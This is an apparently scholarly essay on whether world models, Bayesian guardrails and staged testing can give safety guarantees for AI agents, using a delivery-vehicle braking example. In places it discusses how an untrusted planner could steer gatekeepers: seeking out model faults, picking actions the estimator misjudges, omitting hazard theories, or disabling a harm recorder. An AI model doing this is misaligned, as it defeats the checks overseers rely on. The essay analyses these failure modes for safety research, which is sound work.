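When nobody can be certain that the real outcome lies in M(s, a), Dalrymple and colleagues use the guarantee from their answer to the objection about complexity, that n steps will all be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Here ε is an upper limit on the probability, at each step, that the real outcome falls outside M(s, a). The induction holds until the first such error. If no earlier step had an error, the next step avoids one with probability at least 1 − ε, and multiplying these factors over n steps gives the formula.

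For n = 10,000, the guaranteed probability is about 0.37 if ε is 0.0001, and about 0.99 if ε is 0.000001. A gatekeeper that decides once a second reaches 10,000 steps in less than three hours. To guarantee 99% for a year of continuous operation, ε would have to be about 3 in 10 billion. These probabilities are lower limits. The real probability of safety may be much higher because many errors do no harm, but guaranteeing a higher figure would require a further argument about which errors are harmless.

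The multiplication also requires that the chance of an error at the next step is at most ε whatever has happened so far. An average error rate is not enough. Suppose we know only that each of 10,000 steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of an error. Every run might then contain exactly one error, at a random step, so the guaranteed probability of an error-free run is zero instead of the 0.37 that the multiplication gives.

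Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, has a closely related result, the simulation lemma. It limits how far the value of a policy in a model can differ from the value of the same policy in the world. Value here means the expected total reward, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ for some discount factor γ below 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state the original version. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the model has the rewards right, then

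|V_world − V_model| ≤ γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²).

ε_T is the sum of the differences between the real and modelled probabilities of each next state, taken at the state and policy where that sum is largest. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter, so *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the possible error grows with the square of the time horizon.

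Lobel and Parr improved the bound by tracking overlap, the total probability on which the model and the world agree. At least 1 − ε_T/2 of the overlap remains after each step, so at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ remains after t steps. This is the same as the error budget, with ε equal to ε_T/2. Therefore, if the model gives a probability p of harm within n steps, the real probability is at most p + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting p to zero gives the formula of Dalrymple and colleagues.

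Small errors matter a lot over long periods. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible value is 100. If the model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step (ε_T = 0.02), the original lemma limits the error in value only to 99, which is almost no limit. The improved limit is about 50. Lobel and Parr construct a model and a world whose values differ by that much, which proves that the limit can't be lowered.

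### Why a planner changes the error rate

Both results need a limit on the model's error that holds in every state the system might reach. Testers rarely have one, and usually have only an average error over the situations they tested. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma that uses an average, but it is taken over the states and actions that the policy under evaluation visits in the model. When a different policy collected the data, the survey's second version of the lemma adds a term for the difference between the two policies.

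The icy bridge that test drivers crossed once in a thousand trips shows how large that difference can be. Suppose the model is wrong on one crossing in ten and right everywhere else. The tests correctly measure an ε of 0.0001 per trip for the test drivers, and over ten of their trips the budget gives a probability of at least 0.999 that the model makes no error. For a planner that takes the bridge on every trip, ε is 0.1, and the probability over ten trips is about 0.35.

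Planners tend to select plans that the model overrates, even when nobody intends this. Suppose 1,000 routes all take equally long, and a model's estimate for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one minute. On average, the route that looks fastest will take about 3.2 minutes longer than predicted, because the planner picks the route whose time the model underestimates most. With a million routes, the figure is about 4.9 minutes. A more thorough search therefore makes the estimate for the chosen plan less trustworthy, even though the model hasn't changed. A gatekeeper has the same problem if it receives only the most rewarding of many plans, since those are more likely to involve a danger that the model left out.

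Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, analyse this as a game between someone who builds a simulator and an adversary who looks for the policy whose value the simulator gets most wrong. They note that a model can be 99% accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition that an adversary learns to revisit. They also prove that searching for that policy is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which the reward at each step is an estimate of the model's error there. If an untrusted AI proposes the plans, the skill that makes it a good planner would also help it find the model's faults. But testers can run the same search before the system goes into use.

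Dann and colleagues did this in their experiments, repeatedly sending a policy to where the simulator seemed most wrong, collecting data there and retraining the simulator. They then trained new policies entirely inside the simulator and tested them in the environment it was meant to imitate. These policies came close to the best possible performance in all four tasks, which included balancing a pole on a cart. Policies trained in a conventionally trained simulator failed in three of the four. In a separate test on a pendulum, choosing between the two simulators by average error would have meant choosing the wrong one, because the method raised the average error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the sensitive regions from 0.178 to 0.081.

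The "real" environments in these experiments were themselves physics simulators, so a failed attempt did no damage. The method works by visiting the places where the model is wrong, and with a real vehicle on ice, some of those visits would end in crashes.

A sound over-approximation needs no such search because the inclusion covers every state and action, including those only a clever planner would reach. An error budget loses that protection unless ε is a limit for every policy the planner might choose, and such a limit is nearly as hard to establish as the inclusion. If the model is certain to be wrong in one situation and the planner can go straight there, the only valid ε is 1. The budget is useful for rare random faults, such as a sensor that occasionally fails whatever the system does, but it doesn't make a rule the author forgot any easier to handle.

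### Can a sound model also be useful?

Ammann argues that the approach deserves serious investment but doesn't claim that it will certainly succeed. Ammann says critics who call the world too complex to model confuse soundness with precision. A model can combine probabilities with nondeterminism, and it often needs to describe only one level of detail. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind that learned to play entirely in simulation. The hardest thing to simulate was the contact between the bat's soft rubber and the ball, which the engineers represented with three extra springs. That was good enough for the robot to beat most people. Ammann also expects AI assistants to make such models much cheaper to write.

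Hatfield-Dodds replied that it is "risible" to claim that over-approximations can feasibly be both sound and useful, and asked for a demonstration project instead of more papers. Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates present the approach as suited to well-understood, closed domains when discussing whether it can work, but say that current or near-future AI needs rigorous guarantees when discussing why it matters. Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring a system for surprises an excellent idea, but said it would be pointless for anyone who really believed in the guarantee.

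The last point is weaker than the others. The guarantee is conditional on the model, so someone can accept the whole proof and still want to know when the model has stopped fitting. The table-tennis robot doesn't help Ammann much on the main question, though. It shows that a simple abstraction can be adequate for winning most games, but a misjudged bounce only loses the robot a point. Ammann acknowledges that the three springs have no certified limit on their error, which a sound model needs. Modelling with fewer resources is a real advantage, but the language models in the earlier tests could write programs quickly and still omit rules.

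The two sides partly agree. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of adding formal tools to current practice, and Ammann doesn't present the approach as a complete answer to the risks of AI. Ammann thinks it is best suited to areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids, supply chains and research laboratories. Ammann doesn't recommend it for chatbots, because nobody could formally specify safety for something as open as natural language. But Hatfield-Dodds objects to sound over-approximations without making an exception for grids or supply chains.

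A demonstration in one of those places could settle much of this. The builders would have to publish the model and the conditions it covers in advance, so that they couldn't widen it after each surprise. A capable planner and a team of sceptics would then try to produce an outcome that the model doesn't allow. The builders would also report how much of the system's useful work the gatekeeper had blocked, since a model that allows every outcome would pass the first part of the test. For the braking rule, this would mean driving on real hills for a winter and recording every stop weaker than 1 m/s² and the number of late deliveries.

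If several cautious models survived determined attack while the systems still did most of what their owners wanted, Hatfield-Dodds would be wrong about those domains. Ammann would be wrong if builders kept having to choose between a model that sceptics broke and one so cautious that the system could not do its work. For now, the argument for feasibility rests mainly on engineered settings, where people can bolt down the robot or close the road. For a system that mainly talks to people, the model would have to allow for every way a person might respond to advice or persuasion, and it is hard to see what a verifier could still prove.

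## Can a set of rival models, weighted by evidence, bound the risk?

The cautious braking model has to allow for ice on every cold road, because its author can't know where the ice is. Another approach is to write down several definite models, use the evidence to decide which are still believable, and guard only against the harms those predict. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) worked out what this approach can guarantee. Each model, which they call a theory, gives a probability for everything the system might observe and for the harm an action might cause.

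Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. If the committee averages its members' estimates of a risk, the others' low estimates can pull the average below the correct one. If it acts on the highest estimate instead, it can't underestimate the risk, because the correct estimate is among those it considered. Real theories aren't equally believable, so they weight each one by its posterior probability and set aside those whose probability is too low.

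### Three theories about a bridge

Suppose a delivery vehicle approaches a bridge on a winter evening. The surface could be dry, wet or icy, and the vehicle's software assigns each theory a prior, which is its probability before the evidence. The thermometer and camera then supply readings that are 15 times as probable on a dry bridge, and three times as probable on a wet one, as on an icy one. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the probability of the readings under that theory, then rescales the results to sum to one.

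| Theory | Prior | Relative probability of the readings | Posterior | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.6 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Wet | 0.3 | 3 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Black ice | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.6 |

The average crash probability, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.0009 + 0.0018 + 0.006 = 0.0087. A gatekeeper that accepts risks of up to 1% would let the vehicle cross. Over thousands of such evenings, the average would predict the number of crashes well if the numbers in the table are right. But tonight's risk is 60% if the bridge is icy, so the average isn't an upper limit on it.

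### Independent observations

Bengio and colleagues prove two results. The simpler one assumes that the observations are independent draws from a single fixed distribution, like repeated tosses of one coin. It also assumes that the theories are distinct and can be numbered in a list, possibly an infinite one, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero. Under these conditions, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches one as observations accumulate.

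This can happen quickly. Suppose 20% of a vehicle's stops are weak, as the true theory predicts, while a rival theory predicts 10%. Each stop adds an average of about 0.044 to the natural logarithm of the odds in favour of the true theory. A hundred stops therefore typically multiply the odds by about 85, and two hundred by about 7,000.

To bound the risk, the gatekeeper multiplies each theory's posterior by its harm probability, picks the theory with the largest product, and uses that theory's harm probability as the limit. For the bridge, the products are 0.0009, 0.0018 and 0.006, so it picks black ice and the limit is 0.6. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, a limit chosen this way is never lower than the true risk. This is because, once the true theory has the highest posterior, any theory with an equal or larger product must have a harm probability at least as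 high.

The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough, and a gatekeeper can't determine whether it has enough. The assumption that observations are independent is also unrealistic, as the authors acknowledge. A vehicle that learns about its roads changes its routes, which changes the data it collects. The roads themselves also change with the seasons.

### Observations that change over time

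The second result doesn't need independence. The gatekeeper ranks the theories from highest to lowest posterior. It counts a theory as plausible if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The cautious bound is the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory.

With α = 0.05, the wet theory is plausible because 0.09 is more than 0.05 × 0.99. The black ice theory is not plausible because 0.01 is less than 0.05 × 1. The bound is therefore 0.02. With α = 0.005, the black ice theory is plausible too, and the bound rises to 0.6.

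The theorem gives a condition for choosing α:

*If α is less than δ times the prior on the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory stays in the plausible set at all times.*

As long as the true theory is in the set, the cautious bound can't be lower than the true risk. The last column below shows the theorem applied to the case where the bridge is icy and the true theory had a prior of 0.1.

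| α | Plausible theories | Cautious bound | Guaranteed probability that black ice always stays in the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Dry | 0.001 | 0% |
| 0.05 | Dry, wet | 0.02 | 50% |
| 0.005 | Dry, wet, black ice | 0.6 | 95% |

The first row shows that this rule isn't always more cautious than averaging. When α is large, only the leading theory remains, and its estimate of 0.001 is well below the average of 0.0087.

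### Why the evidence rarely rules out the truth

Misleading observations can lower the posterior probability of the true theory. The theorem holds because they seldom lower it very far, no matter how the data arise.

Let p be the current posterior probability of the true theory, and let W = 1/p. For each possible next observation z, let T(z) be its probability under the true theory, and let A(z) be its average probability under all the theories, weighted by their posteriors. By Bayes' rule, observing z multiplies p by T(z)/A(z), and therefore W by A(z)/T(z).

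Since the theory is true, z really does occur with probability T(z). The expected value of the next W is therefore

W × Σ T(z) × A(z)/T(z) = W × Σ A(z) ≤ W,

where the sum runs over the observations that the true theory considers possible. The T(z) cancel, and the A(z) are probabilities, so they can't add up to more than one. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected next value is never above its present value a supermartingale.

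For example, suppose the true theory gives a 50% chance that the wheels will slip on the next bend, a rival gives 10%, and each theory has a posterior of 0.5. W is then 2, and the average probability of a slip is 30%. A slip would change W to 2 × 0.3/0.5 = 1.2, which raises the true theory's posterior to 0.83. No slip would change W to 2 × 0.7/0.5 = 2.8, which lowers it to 0.36. Each outcome happens half the time, so the expected W is still 2.

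The last step uses Ville's inequality (1939). If a nonnegative supermartingale starts at W₀, the probability that it ever reaches W₀/δ is at most δ. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from holding. If the price had more than a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 times its starting value, an investor could expect a profit by buying the share and waiting to sell at that price.

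So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior never falls below δ times its prior. If α is smaller than that, the true theory always passes the plausibility test. This bound can't be improved in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case in which the first observation has probability δ under the true theory and is certain under a rival, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. With probability δ, that observation occurs and permanently lowers the true theory's posterior.

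### The price of a small prior

The bridge example had only three theories, so the true one could have a prior of 0.1. If its prior were instead one in a million and δ were 0.01, α would have to be below one in a hundred million. A theory with a posterior of one in fifty million would then count as plausible. If that theory predicted a 90% chance of a crash on every bridge, the vehicle would never cross one.

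A prior of one in a million isn't especially small. A common way to assign priors to all possible programs is to halve the prior for each extra bit of length. One in a million then corresponds to a program of about 20 bits, or less than three characters of ordinary text. A 1,000-character program takes 8,000 bits, and even if it could be compressed to 1,000 bits, its prior would be about 10⁻³⁰¹.

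Adding theories makes the list more likely to include the true one, but each addition takes probability from the others, so α has to shrink. A smaller α lets in more theories that predict disaster.

The gatekeeper could reduce the problem by first watching without acting, then using the resulting posteriors as new priors. If the true theory's posterior had risen to 0.5 by then, an α just below 0.005 would be enough for δ = 0.01. This is probably how anyone would use the method in practice. But choosing α this way requires a lower limit on the true theory's posterior, and nobody knows which theory is true. Watching also raises that posterior only relative to rivals that made different predictions about what was observed.

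### A slot machine that explodes

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent. An arm's average reward is the number of its features that are on a hidden list, and each pull adds random variation. The agent can see the features but has to infer the list from its rewards. It starts with 1,024 theories, one for each possible list (2¹⁰), and gives them equal priors.

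If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the best arm's average reward, so an agent that pursues high rewards also risks an explosion. This design is meant to imitate cases in which profit conflicts with safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail, the paper's name for the gatekeeper, rejects every arm. The experiment ran 10,000 episodes and compared guardrails that used different estimates of the risk.

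With α near zero, the guardrail based on the second theorem rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near one, it rejected few actions, and explosions were frequent. Taking more risk increased the agent's reward up to a point, but when the limit on risk was lenient, episodes ended so early that the reward began to fall. For middling values of α, the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the plain average, sometimes slightly better and sometimes slightly worse. The guardrail based on the first theorem was very cautious, even though its assumption of independent data was false here.

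The theorem gives a guarantee only at the cautious end of this range. The true model has a prior probability of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, and an α above about 0.001 gives no guarantee. The performance of the intermediate settings was probably due to the particular game.

The limit on acceptable risk also mattered. Even a guardrail that used the true theory, which a real guardrail would not have, allowed many explosions when the limit was 10% per action. If every action carried that risk, the probability of an explosion within 25 steps would be 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

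In the experiments, when α was large, the cautious bound was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem requires. But for actions with a true risk of 50%, a large α usually gave an estimate that was too low. The high overall rate came from less dangerous actions, where an underestimate matters less.

In this experiment, the hidden list was always one of the 1,024 theories, and a computer could calculate every posterior exactly. The results therefore show how caution trades off against reward when the main assumption is true, but they don't test that assumption.

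### When the true theory is missing

Statisticians call a set of theories misspecified if none of them is true. The theorem guarantees nothing for such a set, because the prior on the truth is zero and no α can be less than δ times zero. If nobody had thought of black ice, the highest crash probability that any theory gave for the bridge would be 0.02, and no choice of α could raise the bound above that.

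Bengio and colleagues give a simple example of what the posteriors can do in such a case. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories with a prior above zero are that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 tosses, heads and tails typically differ by about 32, which gives odds of several hundred thousand to one in favour of a false theory. Luck determines which theory is favoured, and this will keep changing for as long as the tosses continue.

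More often, the posterior settles on one wrong theory. White, Bandy and Portone (2026), in *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, fitted a straight line to noisy data from a sine wave, using 15, 50 and then 250 points. With more data, the posterior supported a narrower range of lines, although no line was right. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that extra data reduce the influence of a poor prior but generally don't cure a wrong model. The posterior settles on the theory that assigned the highest average log probability to what happened.

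The theory that best predicts the data overall may be badly wrong about the danger. Suppose a vehicle has logged 10,000 stops, ten of them on ice. Theory A leaves out ice and theory B includes it, but neither is exactly true. On each ordinary stop, A gave the observed distance a probability 1% higher than B did. On each icy stop, B's probability was 150 times higher than A's. The icy stops multiply the odds in favour of B by 150¹⁰, but the ordinary stops multiply the odds in favour of A by 1.01⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is more. If the two theories began with equal priors, the odds now favour A by more than 10²¹ to one. Any practical α would exclude B, even though only B includes ice.

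Statisticians have remedies for part of this problem. One is the tempered posterior, which raises each theory's probability for the data to a power w below one, so that the evidence counts for less. With w = 0.1, the odds against B shrink from 10²¹ to about 140 to one, and B is plausible again at α = 0.005. The drawback is slower learning, since ten stops now count as one. Jewson reviews several ways of choosing w, as well as methods that replace the usual measure of fit with one less sensitive to outliers.

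*Robust Bayesian Inference via Variational Approximations of Generalized Rho-Posteriors* (2026) reports that, under misspecification, a single corrupted observation can pull the posterior arbitrarily far from the truth. This happens because a theory loses all its credibility if the data contain something to which it gave zero probability. Suppose a theory describes the road perfectly but doesn't account for sensor faults, and it rules out braking harder than 8 m/s². One faulty reading of 9 m/s² would permanently eliminate it.

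These remedies reweight the theories on the list but can't add a missing one. White and colleagues also point out that many adjusted posteriors still narrow as data accumulate and can still predict badly. They prefer methods that score the spread of the predictions directly. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) finds that the posterior's tendency to settle on the closest wrong value is fragile, and gives only limited support for basing decisions on that value.

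Engineers can sometimes detect misspecification. White and colleagues mention two warning signs: too many observations fall outside the predicted range, and the errors lean to one side. A posterior alone wouldn't reveal misspecification, because it only compares the theories with one another, so one of several bad theories can have a posterior of 99%. But the warning signs appear only where there are data, so they wouldn't help with a bridge that no vehicle had yet crossed in winter.

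### Theories that the data can't tell apart

Two theories can agree about everything anyone has observed and disagree about an action that nobody has tried. Each observation then multiplies both posteriors by the same factor, so the odds between the theories remain equal to the prior odds. For example, if two theories make the same predictions about a bridge in summer but disagree about whether it is safe in winter, a thousand summer crossings won't help a gatekeeper decide between them.

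Bengio and colleagues discuss two theories that define the variable called harm differently. In one, it is 1 whenever harm has occurred, and in the other, it is 1 whenever somebody or something has recorded harm. The two make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so no amount of correct data favours the first. But their predictions differ for an action that injures somebody and disables the recorder, and a system that relied on the second theory would classify that action as safe.

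The pessimistic rule helps here because the gatekeeper acts on whichever plausible theory predicts more harm. If α is small enough, both theories will almost certainly stay in the plausible set until the recording first fails, so the gatekeeper can block the first attempt if the first theory counts tampering with the recorder as harmful. Averaging the theories would give that prediction of harm some weight, but perhaps not enough to block the action.

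This protection has to work the first time, because each collision the recorder misses would lead the gatekeeper to give more weight to the wrong theory, even if somebody was hurt. Suppose the first theory gives a 1% probability to a record of "no impact", and the second gives nearly 100%. If the vehicle hits something and the recorder still reports "no impact", the odds in favour of the first theory fall by a factor of about 100. Three such records would reduce them by a factor of about a million.

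The same feature of Bayes' rule can make a gatekeeper far too cautious. A theory might match every observation so far and predict that the next vehicle to carry a blue parcel will explode. If no vehicle has carried one, the data can't count against that prediction. Bengio and colleagues list this as their first open problem, since some simple theories will predict harm from harmless actions however much data there is. They suggest a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour. That would rule out the blue-parcel theory as soon as the mentor safely transported one by vehicle, but a mentor can't demonstrate every action that a highly capable system might propose.

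The verdict on an unprecedented action therefore depends heavily on the priors. Somebody has to decide in advance that the explosion theory deserves less weight than the theory about winter ice. People can give good reasons for this based on what they know about parcels and water, but those reasons don't come from the theorem or the recorded data.

### Finding the worst plausible theory

A computer can go through 1,024 theories one at a time. A realistic set would be far too large for that, so a gatekeeper would need to estimate the posteriors and search for the most pessimistic plausible theory each time it considered an action. The paper's plan is to train neural networks for both tasks, though it acknowledges that finding the plausible set is much harder than estimating the posterior.

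In the bridge example, if the search overlooks black ice, the average falls only from 0.0087 to about 0.003, but the cautious bound falls from 0.6 to 0.02. Random sampling in proportion to the posterior is a poor way to find such theories. A theory with a posterior of one in a hundred million appears about once in a hundred million samples, yet the guarantee may depend on including it.

An agent that proposes actions to the gatekeeper could also learn which dangerous actions the estimator scores as safe. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem and don't offer a solution. The theorem applies to exact posteriors, so a practical system would need an added margin for approximation error, and evidence that the margin is large enough even for actions a capable agent has selected.

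They also suggest using partial theories, which describe how something could go wrong without describing the whole world. This might remove the need for one complete theory that is right about everything, which is also an aim of infra-Bayesianism. In the bridge example, "there may be ice here tonight" would be enough to stop the vehicle without a theory of the traffic or the parcels, but a person or a system would still have to think of the possibility of ice.

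### One author for all the theories

A committee seems reassuring partly because its members are different people. If one AI writes all the rival theories, they may share its blind spots. If ten authors each independently have a 30% chance of overlooking a hazard, the chance that all ten overlook it is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that the AI behind all ten theories doesn't know about the hazard, the chance that all ten omit it is at least 5%. The same would be true of ten thousand theories from that AI.

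We lack direct evidence of how often this happens in Bayesian ensembles. The game experiments give some reason for concern, since Aguilar Martín's language models kept omitting the same tie-break, and the models that Djaffal and colleagues tested did badly on some of the same games. Asking one AI for more theories can still correct its random slips, and authors with different training or sources of information should help more. A careful modeller would test how often their theories fail together before counting agreement among ten theories as ten pieces of evidence.

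Weighting theories by evidence doesn't correct for a factor they all omit. If every theory omits ice, observations of ice lower the probability of the data under every theory, but the posteriors still sum to one. An AI seeking approval for a dangerous action could exploit this by writing many theories that differ in harmless ways and leaving out the one that would reveal the danger.

### The Scientist AI

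Bengio now pursues these ideas at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that is developing a system called Scientist AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a guardrail that blocks other AI systems' actions when the estimated harm exceeds a threshold. The paper leaves open whether this would guarantee safety, especially against an agent that hides its goals.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) presents a formal safety case for a neural network, the Predictor, that estimates the posterior probability of any statement in ordinary language. Its training data distinguish established facts from claims that somebody made, so that it can learn from a false claim without accepting it. Training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers, which is meant to prevent it from developing goals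 of its own and giving false answers to achieve them.

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the guardrail with a user who asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would. The guardrail then estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, and the system withholds the answer. To decide, the system compares the risk from answering with the risk from giving no answer, which assumes that withholding is the safe choice. This is reasonable for the toxin question, but a vehicle on a motorway would need a safer fallback than doing nothing.

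The main theorem is about whether training might produce a dangerous Predictor. It limits the probability of this to

C × R.

The paper groups untrained Predictors by how well they score on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. For example, to cause such harm, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If each error had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

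They offer that figure only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A single gap in the Predictor's knowledge could cause all 10,000 errors without any hidden goal. They acknowledge that dangerous Predictors could be much more common if harmful errors lie in the directions in which equally accurate Predictors differ most. They also acknowledge that neither C nor R can be computed directly in practice, though testers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors.

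Even if both numbers are tiny, the theorem measures danger relative to the ideal posterior rather than the real world. If the posterior misses a hazard, a Predictor that matches the posterior perfectly doesn't count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues (2026) state that their theorems don't settle whether the posterior covers the relevant hazards, and they leave harm from honest mistakes out of the argument. They also have to assume that a guardrail using the ideal posterior would be safe over a whole period of use, because small risks from many releases could add up to a large one.

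The design is also less cautious than the one in the 2024 paper. Its guardrail uses the Predictor's single risk estimate, which averages over theories, rather than the estimate from the most pessimistic plausible theory. For the bridge, the average is 0.0087 and the pessimistic estimate is 0.6. Averaging avoids the search for rare theories, and designers can compensate for the lower estimate with a stricter threshold. But a threshold strict enough to block the icy bridge would also block many actions whose risk really is about 1%.

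The assumption that the truth is on the list has a reasonable defense. The theories can be programs of any length, so the list includes every scientific model that anyone could write as a program. This makes the truth much less likely to be missing in principle. But most theories on a list that long have minute priors, and a system with limited computing power can consider only a few of them.

In the Scientist AI, a second trained component called the Explainer does much of that selection. It proposes statements that might explain the data or bear on a question, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are. If people in the training data have warned that a bridge freezes, the Explainer has to include the claim that it does freeze among its statements when a question involves it. This helps the system avoid overlooking hazards that somebody has written about. A hazard that nobody has described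 may be missed if the Explainer doesn't propose it, and running the same Explainer again may not help.

The Predictor might also have knowledge that it can't put into words. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) accepted that the design doesn't fully solve the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows, but argued that it would still be safe enough because such a system might withhold knowledge but wouldn't lie. For a guardrail, though, failing to report that the bridge is icy can be as harmful as lying about it.

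LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the safety case as resting on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale. One informative experiment would be to remove every mention of a known hazard from the training data, then ask the system about actions that the hazard makes dangerous. If its risk estimates rose because the situation was unfamiliar, that would be good evidence that it can allow for theories nobody has given it. If they stayed low, adding more data of the same kind would probably only make the system more confident.

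## What can staged testing and monitoring establish?

If nobody who worked on a model thought of a hazard, a wider range or a longer list of theories may well leave it out too. To find such gaps, proponents of guaranteed safe AI also propose that developers introduce a system in stages, so that early mistakes do little damage, and keep comparing the model with observations once the system is in use.

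### Four stages

For the delivery vehicle, the path might look like this:

| Stage | What it adds to the case for the model | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded trips | The model predicts what followed the actions that drivers took | Actions that no driver took |
| Simulation | The vehicle stays safe over many long runs, including dangerous ones | Whether the simulator matches the world |
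| Operation alongside a driver, without control | The model copes with live sensors and today's roads | What the AI's own actions would cause |
| Limited control for short periods | The AI's actions have the results that the model predicts | Rare events, slow effects and conditions outside the trial |

Replay is easy to run, and developers can repeat it after every change to the model. But careful drivers slow down on ice, so the log may contain no hard braking on ice and may show fewer crashes on icy days than on dry ones. A model could fit that log perfectly and still badly mispredict what would happen if an AI kept its speed on ice. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, makes the general point that predicting what is likely to happen is different from working out what would happen if somebody deliberately changed the conditions. The second task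 is harder, and safety arguments often depend on it.

When the AI runs alongside a driver, it receives live data and records what it would have done. Developers have the model's predictions before anyone knows the outcome, so they can't do what the groundwater modellers did and quietly adjust the model to fit. However, if the AI would have crossed the bridge and the driver took the detour, nobody learns whether the bridge was safe. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) describes how developers of automated cars deal with a similar problem. When a trained operator takes over from a test car, engineers work out afterwards whether the car would have crashed without the intervention. They do this with a model of the car and the traffic, so the answer depends on how accurate that model is.

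Limited control is the first stage at which the AI's plans have real consequences and a skilled planner acts under the real rules. In Aguilar Martín's game of Beacon, skilled planning under the real rules exposed errors that 2,000 random games had missed. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again. A shorter period makes each proof easier, because the proof covers fewer steps, but leaves less time to complete the next proof.

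Short approval periods are useful because people can learn about the system between renewals, and because the system stops unless somebody has a reason to let it continue. Shortening the periods doesn't reduce the total risk by itself. If each day carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious error, a year of daily renewals carries a risk of about 3.6%, the same as a single year-long approval.

### When a learned simulator counts as evidence

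Simulation is the only place where developers can let an AI crash repeatedly without hurting anyone. Engineers traditionally built simulators from physical equations and compared the results with measurements. Some newer simulators are neural networks that learn from video and generate footage of what would happen next. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* that the existing standards for approving simulators don't fit these networks. The standards assume that a simulator can be checked against an independent reference, but no recording exists of the futures these networks generate.

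The training data cause a further difficulty, called the action-coverage gap. A network trained on human driving has evidence only about the actions that people took. A policy under test may take other actions, and the network will generate equally convincing footage for those.

Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, each of which requires the ones before it:

- **L0:** The footage looks realistic.
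- **L1:** Different actions lead to correspondingly different results.
- **L2:** The developers have stated the conditions and the length of time for which the simulator's reactions match reality, and the simulator refuses to run outside them.
- **L3:** When a test fails, engineers can tell whether the simulator or the tested policy was at fault.
- **L4:** Within the stated conditions, good results in the simulator go with good results in the world.

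Only at L4 would a simulated result count as evidence in a safety case.

They applied the lower levels to two driving simulators, Vista from 2024 and Epona from 2025, using 400 clips of real traffic. They commanded a manoeuvre in each clip, and a separate program identified the manoeuvre in the generated video. Vista's footage scored better on the standard measure of realism, but it showed the commanded manoeuvre only 33% of the time, compared with 54% for Epona and 12.5% for guessing. Vista's average distance from the commanded path stayed within half a lane's width for 1.6 seconds, and Epona's for 3.2. The vehicle in the braking example can need 5.5 seconds to stop from 20 m/s, so neither simulator could support a claim about the whole stop.

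That experiment tested only whether the simulators followed commands, not whether a real car would have moved in the same way. Oefinger and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown the proposed levels to be sufficient or in the right order. There is also no general method for detecting inputs outside a simulator's training.

A world model written as a program is easier to assess, because engineers can compare its friction formula with measured friction. But the requirements of L2 and L4 apply to it equally. The developers of the braking model would have to state that it covers dry asphalt, prevent the software from using it elsewhere, and show that vehicles stop in time on the road when the model predicts they will.

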